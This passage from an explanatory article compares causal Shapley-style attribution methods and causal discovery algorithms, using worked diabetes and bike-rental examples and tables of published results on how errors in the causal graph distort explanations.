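Martin and Haufe prove in general that a feature's cc-Shapley value is zero if it has no open path to the target in the causal graph. A path is open if association can flow along it, and a collider blocks a path unless the analysis conditions on the observed value of the collider or one of its effects. Intervening on the context only deletes arrows, so it can't open a blocked path. If the graph is faithful, meaning all independence in the data comes from blocked paths, the result covers every feature that is independent of the target.

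However, the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction. For the patient in the example, the probability of diabetes falls from 0.15 to 0.003, a change of about −0.15, while the cc-Shapley values add up to +0.04. The missing −0.18 is the score that the method removed from carbohydrates. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that cc-Shapley values generally lack the efficiency property, and say that treating feature and context unequally is necessary to remove collider bias.

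The loss is serious for this patient because a doctor would see one score of 0 and one that points toward diabetes, although the patient is almost certainly healthy. The asymmetric Shapley values of 0 and −0.15 give a better account. They show that knowing about the breakfast alone does not change the predicted risk, and that the glucose reading lowers it once we know about the breakfast.

Martin and Haufe prefer their own method because ASVs treat causes and effects of the target inconsistently. Suppose a disease raises a marker in the blood, which produces a symptom. ASVs add the marker before the symptom, so the symptom gets 0. If the symptom instead caused the marker and the marker caused the disease, ASVs would add the symptom first and give it full credit for what it reveals about the disease. cc-Shapley values give it half of that credit in both cases. Whether the ASV result is a flaw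 depends on the question being asked, because the symptom adds nothing to the prediction once the marker is known.

### Experiments with cc-Shapley values

The largest test used 3,000 random linear causal models with eight features and a target. For each model, Martin and Haufe measured how the relationship between one feature and the target changed when they added a second feature as context. If the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the first feature's regression coefficient a lot, while setting it by intervention left the coefficient almost unchanged. An algorithm inferred the causal graphs from the data, but the simulated data satisfied the algorithm's assumptions.

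A second simulation shows that collider bias can also reverse the sign of a real cause's attribution. In it, a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes affect two measurements of blood sugar. The conditional Shapley values made a high BMI look protective because, once blood sugar is known, a high BMI partly explains it, so diabetes is less likely. The cc-Shapley values for BMI were positive and equal to the association between BMI and diabetes without any context.

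Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins in cells and a published causal graph to predict the level of one protein from the other seven. For the protein P38, conditional Shapley values were negative in many cases where its level was high, although high P38 levels on their own were associated with higher levels of the target. The cc-Shapley values agreed better with these simple associations.

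This agreement is only weak evidence that the scores are correct. Every cc-Shapley value includes the simple association as one of its terms, and Martin and Haufe calculated all the scores on data simulated from a model fitted to the same graph. They had no independent measure of how important each protein should be.

The method also needs more causal knowledge than ASVs do, because it assumes a full causal graph without hidden confounders. It fits two prediction models for every combination of a feature and a context, and the number of contexts doubles with each additional feature. Martin and Haufe haven't yet tested faster approximations.

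### Why an auditor needs to see the breakfast

A score of 0 for carbohydrates is correct for diabetes itself but wrong for the model's prediction. If a clerk enters 60 instead of 100 for the patient's carbohydrates and leaves the glucose reading at 135, the predicted probability of diabetes rises from 0.003 to 0.66. An auditor who relied on the cc-Shapley value would wrongly conclude that errors in this field don't affect the prediction.

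Eating less would not change the model's output. If the patient had really eaten 60 units of carbohydrate, the glucose reading would have been 16 points lower, and the model would again return 0.003. The marginal score of −0.32 describes the effect of changing the carbohydrate entry alone, and it misleads only those who take it as the effect of eating less.

As published, cc-Shapley values can't show how a particular model works, because they describe the actual outcome Y instead of the model's output. Two models that give breakfast very different weights would get the same scores. Martin and Haufe note that the model's output could be used instead, but they prefer to leave out what is specific to one model.

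Haufe and colleagues think an explanation method should give a nonzero score only to features that are statistically associated with the target, and consider this necessary even for finding faults in models. This requirement is too strict for the most basic kind of debugging. Haufe and colleagues themselves list finding out which inputs a model uses as a legitimate purpose, and a developer doing this needs to see the model's suppressors.

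Their warning is more convincing when someone acts on the score. A developer who sees that a diabetes model relies on breakfast might remove the field as irrelevant. The new model would predict risk from the glucose reading alone, and the patient's prediction would rise from 0.003 to 0.37. Its output would now depend on breakfast. For healthy patients with no noise in their readings, it would predict a risk of about 0.003 after an average breakfast and 0.07 after a large one.

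### Which questions need causal knowledge

Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these associations can be read as causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and data rarely satisfy. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct without choosing the assumptions. The warning applies to the features in the world, but marginal scores do have a causal meaning for the entries in a table, because they average the results of changing those entries.

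Debugging can therefore begin without causal knowledge. An engineer can see from the marginal scores that the temperature entry affects the bike-rental model and the season entry does not. Deciding whether a model should use a feature is harder, because a high score looks the same whether the feature is a cause of the target, an effect of it, a confounder or a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues mention that attribution methods helped researchers discover an image classifier's reliance on a watermark. Recognizing this as a fault requires knowing that the watermark and the label are related only because of how the images were collected.

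Fairness raises questions about both the model and the world behind the data. To find out whether a model uses a protected attribute directly, an auditor can change its value and run the model again. If the developers left the attribute out, other features may still stand in for it, and finding them requires data on how the features are related but no causal graph. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with BMI in health data from 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years without using BMI, yet conditional scores attributed part of the prediction to BMI because it correlates with features the model does use. The same calculation could reveal hidden dependence on race or gender, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could also find such stand-ins.

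Neither calculation shows whether the influence is unfair. Even the college admissions test relied on a moral judgment by the analyst. A protected attribute can also be a suppressor. In the blood-pressure example, a model that uses age can avoid mistaking normal blood pressure in older people for a sign of disease, so removing age for the sake of fairness could make the model treat older people worse.

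Finding causes requires causal knowledge, from experiments or assumptions about a causal graph. A model trained only to predict an outcome will use the outcome's effects and suppressor variables as readily as its causes if they improve accuracy. Explanations of the model's predictions can help researchers choose what to investigate, but even the ranking of genes that regulate the interferon response relied on a causal graph.

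Whether advice to a loan applicant requires causal knowledge depends on whether it is meant to change only the entries on the application or the applicant's actual circumstances. If the applicant only wants to know which entry would have led the bank's model to approve the loan, anyone with access to the model can search for it. But an applicant can't legitimately raise the salary entry without earning more, and the steps needed to earn more may affect other entries. Predicting the model's new decision then requires knowing how the features affect one another.

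Advice meant to change the outcome itself also requires knowing what causes it. Haufe and colleagues give the example of treating a symptom, which can lower a model's risk estimate without curing the disease. They cite Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who showed that recommending actions to obtain a different decision generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model behind the data, which observational data alone can't provide. Karimi and colleagues therefore developed methods that work with partial causal knowledge.

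## When the causal graph is wrong, incomplete or inferred from data

Asymmetric Shapley values, causal Shapley values and causal integrated gradients all assume that the user's causal knowledge is correct. A user can make four kinds of mistake: omitting a real causal effect (a missing edge), including one that doesn't exist (a spurious edge), swapping cause and effect (a reversed edge), or leaving a common cause out of the graph (a hidden confounder).

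The bike-rental model that uses both features, 20 · season + 100 · temperature, shows what some of these mistakes do. It predicts −70 for the winter day, and season does affect temperature. Each cell gives the score for season, then the score for temperature:

| Graph the user supplies | ASV (causes first) | Causal Shapley | Causal integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edge | −100, +30 | −60, −10 | −100, +30 |
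| Missing edge | −56, −14 | −20, −50 | −20, −50 |
| Reversed edge | −12, −58 | −16, −54 | −12, −58 |

A missing edge reduces the credit season gets, and a reversed edge reduces it further because temperature also gets credit for part of season's own contribution. The two scores add up to −70 in every cell, so checking the total won't reveal either mistake.

Suppose two features are related only through a hidden confounder, as obesity and sleep apnea may be. With the same numbers, the correct causal Shapley values are −20 and −50, but an analyst who draws an edge from the first feature to the second gets −60 and −10.

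Leaving out a cause also distorts the effects that remain in the graph. Michiels and colleagues tested this for causal integrated gradients with features that each had two direct causes. The median error in the indirect effects was about 29% of their size when both causes were in the graph, and 74% to 79% when one was missing. The method in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) can handle a hidden confounder with an unknown distribution, but the user must know the graph and mark the confounder in it.

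### Corrupting a gene network on purpose

Michiels and colleagues also damaged the graph of their simulated gene network and measured how well causal integrated gradients still found the transcription factors that drive the simulation. With the correct graph, the method scored 97.8 on the scale from 0 (random) to 100 (perfect). These are the scores after they changed a share of the edges among the core genes:

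| Change | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Edges reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| Spurious edges added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Making the same changes among housekeeping genes, which play no part in the cells' development, left the score between 96 and 98. On synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features, removing or reversing edges also did much more damage than adding them.

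Michiels and colleagues suggest that spurious edges do little harm because they carry no signal for the surrogate, the model that predicts each feature from its direct causes. Training shrinks the surrogate's weight for such an edge toward zero, so almost no credit passes along it.

This protection depends on the rest of the graph. In an acyclic causal graph, once a feature's direct causes are known, the feature is independent of everything that isn't one of its effects. Michiels and colleagues added edges without removing true ones or creating loops, so no added "cause" was an effect of the feature, and none gave further information about it once its true causes were known.

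The protection against a spurious edge fails if a true cause is also missing from the graph. If the graph has a spurious edge from temperature to hotel occupation but also has the true edge from season, temperature adds nothing and gets a weight near zero. Without the season edge, the surrogate learns that warm days and full hotels coincide, and temperature gets credit that belongs to season. Real graphs probably contain several kinds of error at once, but the published test introduced one kind at a time.

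### An order has no weight to shrink

Asymmetric Shapley values don't estimate how strong a causal link is, so stating that one feature comes before another excludes half of all feature orders whether the link is strong, weak or nonexistent. If the features are independent, this doesn't change the scores of an additive model, but it can change them when the model contains an interaction. In XOR, for example, stating an order changes the scores from ¼ each to 0 and ½. The tolerance for spurious edges may therefore not extend to methods that use only an order.

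One advantage of a causal order is that the analyst has fewer edges to forget. Once they have correctly placed season before temperature, it doesn't matter whether season acts directly or through other features.

Heskes and colleagues consider Shapley values that average over all orders "much less sensitive to model misspecifications" than asymmetric ones. Their experiments support this for weak or absent links. But a reversed edge can still change causal Shapley values, and in the example above it changes season's score from −60 to −16. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* leaves sensitivity to errors in the graph for future work, so there is less evidence about these methods than about causal integrated gradients.

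### Rankings survive better than effect sizes

*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) studied graph errors in a related task, machine unlearning, which removes the influence of some information from a trained model. Suppose a lender no longer wants its model to use applicants' precise locations. Deleting that column is not enough if the model still uses commute distance, which depends on location. CAFÉ changes the unwanted feature, recalculates the features it affects according to a causal graph, and checks whether the prediction changes.

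They tested CAFÉ on two standard networks, Insurance with 27 variables and ALARM with 37, after adding, deleting or reversing random edges. One measure was how often CAFÉ correctly ordered two features by their influence, where guessing would give 0.5. The other was the average error in the estimated size of the influence:

| Edges corrupted | Insurance, correct order | Insurance, error | ALARM, correct order | ALARM, error |
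|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.936 | 0.015 | 0.951 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.928 | 0.016 | 0.944 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.914 | 0.025 | 0.918 | 0.017 |

Ranking accuracy stayed at 0.89 or higher even with 20% of edges corrupted. The size estimates were less robust, and their error on ALARM doubled at 10% corruption. The damage was still much milder than in the gene network, where reversing a quarter of the core edges caused a 19-point drop. But Michiels and colleagues concentrated their changes on the edges that mattered most, while Mazhar and Galhotra spread a mixture of errors over the whole graph.

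The graph errors never made CAFÉ miss a model that still depended on the unwanted feature, but they did cause false alarms. With 20% of edges corrupted, CAFÉ wrongly flagged 27% of the clean models on Insurance and 40% on ALARM. A single spurious edge to a feature that the clean model used raised these figures to 93% and 80%.

These false alarms are consistent with the finding that spurious edges barely matter, because the two results use different criteria. CAFÉ's strictest setting flags any influence above zero, and a weight fitted to real data is rarely exactly zero. A tiny weight therefore triggers an alarm even though it hardly changes a ranking.

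Graph errors did even less damage in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024), which estimated how image defects like blur and noise affect a classifier's accuracy. Its graphs had five factors and about five edges on average. The true effects averaged about 5 percentage points. Deleting up to four edges increased the average error in the estimates by at most 0.44 points, and adding up to four increased it by at most 0.04. The paper didn't test reversed edges.

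Users can catch some mistakes in a causal graph with a statistical test. Mazhar and Galhotra tested whether the data supported each suspicious edge. The test rejected every spurious edge that had caused a false alarm, and rejected true edges in only 3% of checks. Mazhar and Galhotra caution that such a test can't detect a reversed edge.

### What data can reveal about the graph

Causal discovery, which infers a causal graph from data, is a middle way between asking the user for a graph and doing without one. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, describe a classic method, the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works with conditional-independence tests, which check whether two variables are still associated once others are held fixed:

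1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Test whether each linked pair is independent, first on its own and then with one, two or more other variables held fixed. If it is, remove the link and record which variables were held fixed.
3. Find every case where A and C are both linked to B but not to each other. If B was not among the variables that made A and C independent, B must be a collider, so point both edges at B.
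4. Give a direction to any other edge that would create a loop or a new collider if it pointed the other way.

The algorithm leaves the remaining edges undirected. It assumes faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel, and it assumes that there are no hidden confounders.

With only season and temperature, the PC algorithm finds that the two are dependent and keeps an undirected edge. More data would not help, because any joint distribution can be written both ways:

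p(season) · p(temperature | season) = p(temperature) · p(season | temperature)

Suppose season and temperature are both normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. An analyst can describe temperature as 0.8 · season plus independent noise, or season as 0.8 · temperature plus independent noise. Both equations produce the same distribution of data. Graphs that imply the same independence relations are called Markov equivalent, and conditional-independence tests can't distinguish between them.

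A third variable sometimes helps the algorithm orient the edge between season and temperature. The altitude of the rental station helps because it affects temperature but is unrelated to season. Among days with the same temperature, a high station suggests summer, so the algorithm identifies temperature as a collider and points the edge from season toward it. Hotel occupation doesn't help because it is independent of temperature once season is known, and three graphs fit this finding: season causes both, or a chain runs through season in either direction.

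Without such a variable, the analyst needs other information to determine the direction, such as a known time order or an experiment that sets one variable and observes the other. Some methods instead rely on assumptions about the form of the causal effect.

One of these methods, LiNGAM, assumes linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed. Suppose season is −1 or 1, and temperature equals season plus noise of −½ or ½, with all combinations equally likely. Predicting temperature from season leaves an error of ½ in size, whatever the season. The best line for predicting season from temperature, 0.8 · temperature, leaves errors of 0.2 in size at the two extreme temperatures and 0.6 at the two moderate ones. The error is unrelated to the predictor only in the true direction, from season to temperature. This difference disappears when the noise is normal.

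### Causal SHAP: explanations from a discovered graph

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, combine the PC algorithm with Shapley values, so the user doesn't have to supply a graph. Their method has five steps:

1. The PC algorithm infers a graph of the features and the outcome.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, considers the directed graphs that are compatible with this result and estimates the strength of each edge by regression.
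3. The method calculates causal Shapley values for the model. It draws unknown features in causal order, using linear regression on their direct causes plus normally distributed noise.
4. It multiplies each feature's score by a weight, the feature's share of all causal effects on the outcome. The effect W(i) of feature i is the sum over all directed paths to the outcome of the product of the edge strengths, and the weight is |W(i)| divided by the sum of |W(j)| over all features.
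5. It rescales the scores so that they add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction.

Edges that the PC algorithm leaves undirected cause problems in the second and third steps. If season affects rentals only through temperature, the algorithm cannot direct either edge in the chain from season to temperature to rentals. Three graphs remain possible, and the effect of season on rentals is positive in one and zero in the other two. IDA averages the effect over the possible graphs, which can give a value that is correct in none of them. The third step needs a direction for every edge, and Ng and colleagues don't explain how they choose one for the undirected edges.

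Causal Shapley values describe how the model's output responds to interventions on the features. The weight W(i) describes a feature's effect on the real outcome, so multiplying the two gives a score that neither describes the model nor estimates a causal effect.

For the original model, 100 · temperature, the winter day's causal Shapley values are −40 for season and −10 for temperature. Suppose the graph is correct and the real effects are 80 rentals per unit of season and 100 per unit of temperature. This gives weights of 0.44 and 0.56 and final scores of about −38 and −12. If the analyst records temperature in units a tenth as large, its effect per unit falls to 10, and the scores become −48 and −2. To avoid this, the analyst would have to put all features on a common scale first.

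The weights can also be undefined. In the diabetes example, neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes, so both effects are zero and the weights are 0/0.

Rescaling can also reverse the signs of the scores when some are positive and others negative. Suppose two features have causal Shapley values of +30 and −20 and weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted scores are +9 and −14, which add up to −5. To restore the original total of +10, the method multiplies both by −2. The feature that raised the prediction now has a score of −18, and the one that lowered it has a score of +28.

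The rescaling also undermines one of the paper's theoretical claims. Ng and colleagues prove that before rescaling, a feature's score cannot fall when its contributions to the model rise, and they think it is easy to see that the same holds after it. But with the same weights, if the second feature's causal Shapley value stays at −20 while the first's rises from 60 to 70, the first feature's final score falls from 180 to 150.

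### Testing Causal SHAP

Ng and colleagues used two synthetic data sets with 1,000 cases each. In the first, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, but coffee does not affect the risk. As a reference, Ng and colleagues calculated SHAP scores using only the features that cause the outcome.

| Scores | Smoking | Stress | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.22 | 0.25 | – |
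| Causal SHAP | 5.35 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.95 |
| Shapley Flow | 2.16 | 0.26 | 0 |
| ASV | 5.94 | 1.91 | −0.08 |

Causal SHAP came closest to the reference. Ng and colleagues report root mean squared errors of 0.0167 for Causal SHAP and 3.92 for Kernel SHAP, but these figures are sums of squared errors. The correct values would be 0.09 and 1.40, so Causal SHAP still has the lower error.

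As with breakfast in the diabetes example, the score of 0 for coffee is correct about the disease but probably wrong about the model. Kernel SHAP estimates marginal Shapley values, so its score of 1.95 suggests that the model uses the coffee entry, perhaps as a stand-in for smoking.

In the second data set, diet and sleep affect body mass index, which in turn affects both cardiovascular risk and mental health. Causal SHAP was again closest to the reference overall, though it gave sleep 2.24 instead of 3.64. The PC algorithm recovered the correct graph both times. Both cases are favorable because each graph contains a collider whose causes are independent, which helps the algorithm direct the edges.

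The true graph was unknown for the two real data sets, on irritable bowel syndrome (31 features) and colorectal cancer (21 features). Ng and colleagues added features to the model from most to least important and measured how well it separated patients from healthy people. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP scored 0.859 on the bowel syndrome data and 0.627 on the cancer data, compared with 0.855 and 0.626 for Kernel SHAP. These differences are too small to mean much, since the standard deviation over five runs was about 0.02. Shapley Flow and ASVs, which also used the discovered causal information, did worse than Kernel SHAP on both data sets. The test measures how much features help prediction, whether or not they cause the disease.

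### Allowing for hidden confounders

Causal SHAP assumes that the data contain every common cause. Sani and colleagues drop this assumption. They look for the understandable features, such as the shape of a bird's wing, that generally affect the output of a model that receives only pixels, rather than dividing a single prediction among features. Any list of such features is likely to be incomplete, so some causes of the output will be hidden.

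They infer a graph over the features and the model's prediction with the FCI algorithm, which resembles the PC algorithm but allows for hidden confounders. The only causal knowledge they supply is that the prediction does not affect the features in the image. Three kinds of edge can connect a feature to the prediction:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → prediction | The feature is a cause of the prediction |
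| feature ↔ prediction | A hidden common cause links them, and the feature is not a cause |
| feature o→ prediction | The feature may be a cause, but a hidden confounder could also be responsible |

Sani and colleagues first tested this on simulated images of bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier whose output depended only on horizontal and vertical bars. Horizontal bars also made triangles more likely to appear, so triangles were associated with the output without affecting it. When the researchers left horizontal bars out of the list of features, FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause and linked triangles to the prediction only through a hidden common cause. An analyst can also tell from the second result that an important feature is missing from the list.

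For real images, they repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data and counted how often each feature appeared as a definite or possible cause. With 3,538 bird photographs and 26 features, the most stable causes were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. With 240 chest X-rays, the most stable causes were three findings that doctors associate with pneumonia: collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lung and infiltration. These results are plausible, but there was no known graph to check them against. A stable result can also be wrong if the algorithm makes the same mistake in every resample.

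### How accurate are discovered graphs?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 discovery methods on 1,200 simulated systems with known graphs. Some systems were purely synthetic, some imitated everyday processes such as hospital care, and others included scientific formulas. The methods received 1,000 observations per system. The F1 score combines the share of inferred edges that are correct with the share of true edges found, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the PC algorithm, LiNGAM, a control that fits regressions in a random order, and the best method, which comes from *FoundCause* (2026):

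| Method | Synthetic | Everyday processes | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PC algorithm | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

By this measure, the PC algorithm, which Causal SHAP uses, barely beats the control. The comparison is a little unfair to PC, because the control finds true edges partly by drawing so many. If every edge that would need to be added, removed or reversed counts as an error, PC made about half as many errors as the control on the synthetic systems and about a third as many on the others.

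FoundCause, a neural network trained on simulated causal systems, also allows for hidden confounders. It did much better, but its score of about 0.6 still means that many edges are missing or wrong. The gene-network test suggests that these errors could badly distort an explanation if they include reversed links between important variables. Li and colleagues also warn that pretrained methods may do well partly because the test systems resemble their training data.

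Replacing 200 of the observations with data from interventions raised the score of GIES, a method that searches for the best-fitting graph, from 0.47 to 0.52 on the scientific systems but left it at 0.48 on the synthetic ones.

Li and colleagues found that success on simulated systems doesn't reliably carry over to real data, but few real data sets have a known graph to test against. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes two that do. One covers a network of 11 signaling proteins and includes data from interventions. The other, Causal Chambers, comes from laboratory devices with known physics, whose variables a computer can set directly.

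### Language models and several candidate graphs

A language model may be able to supply causal directions that the data don't determine, since it was trained on many texts in which winter makes the weather cold. Li and colleagues mention CausalGraphBench, which compares graphs proposed by language models with curated ones, and PromptBN, which builds networks with little or no data. They point out that such graphs depend on what the model has learned about the variables' meanings as well as on statistical evidence. A model may therefore score well on a published network only because it has memorized that network, so a good score is weak evidence of how well it would do with new variables.

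When several graphs remain possible, an analyst can calculate the scores under each one. Drenkow and colleagues recommend trying several graphs to see whether the results change, and Ng and colleagues plan to combine several graphs in future work. But averaging the scores can hide disagreement between the graphs. For the original bike-rental model, the causal Shapley values for season and temperature are −40 and −10 if season affects temperature, and 0 and −50 if temperature affects season. The averages, −20 and −30, are wrong under both graphs.

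A range is more informative, from −40 to 0 for season and from −50 to −10 for temperature. Here the analyst can narrow these ranges without more data, because the day's temperature doesn't determine the season.
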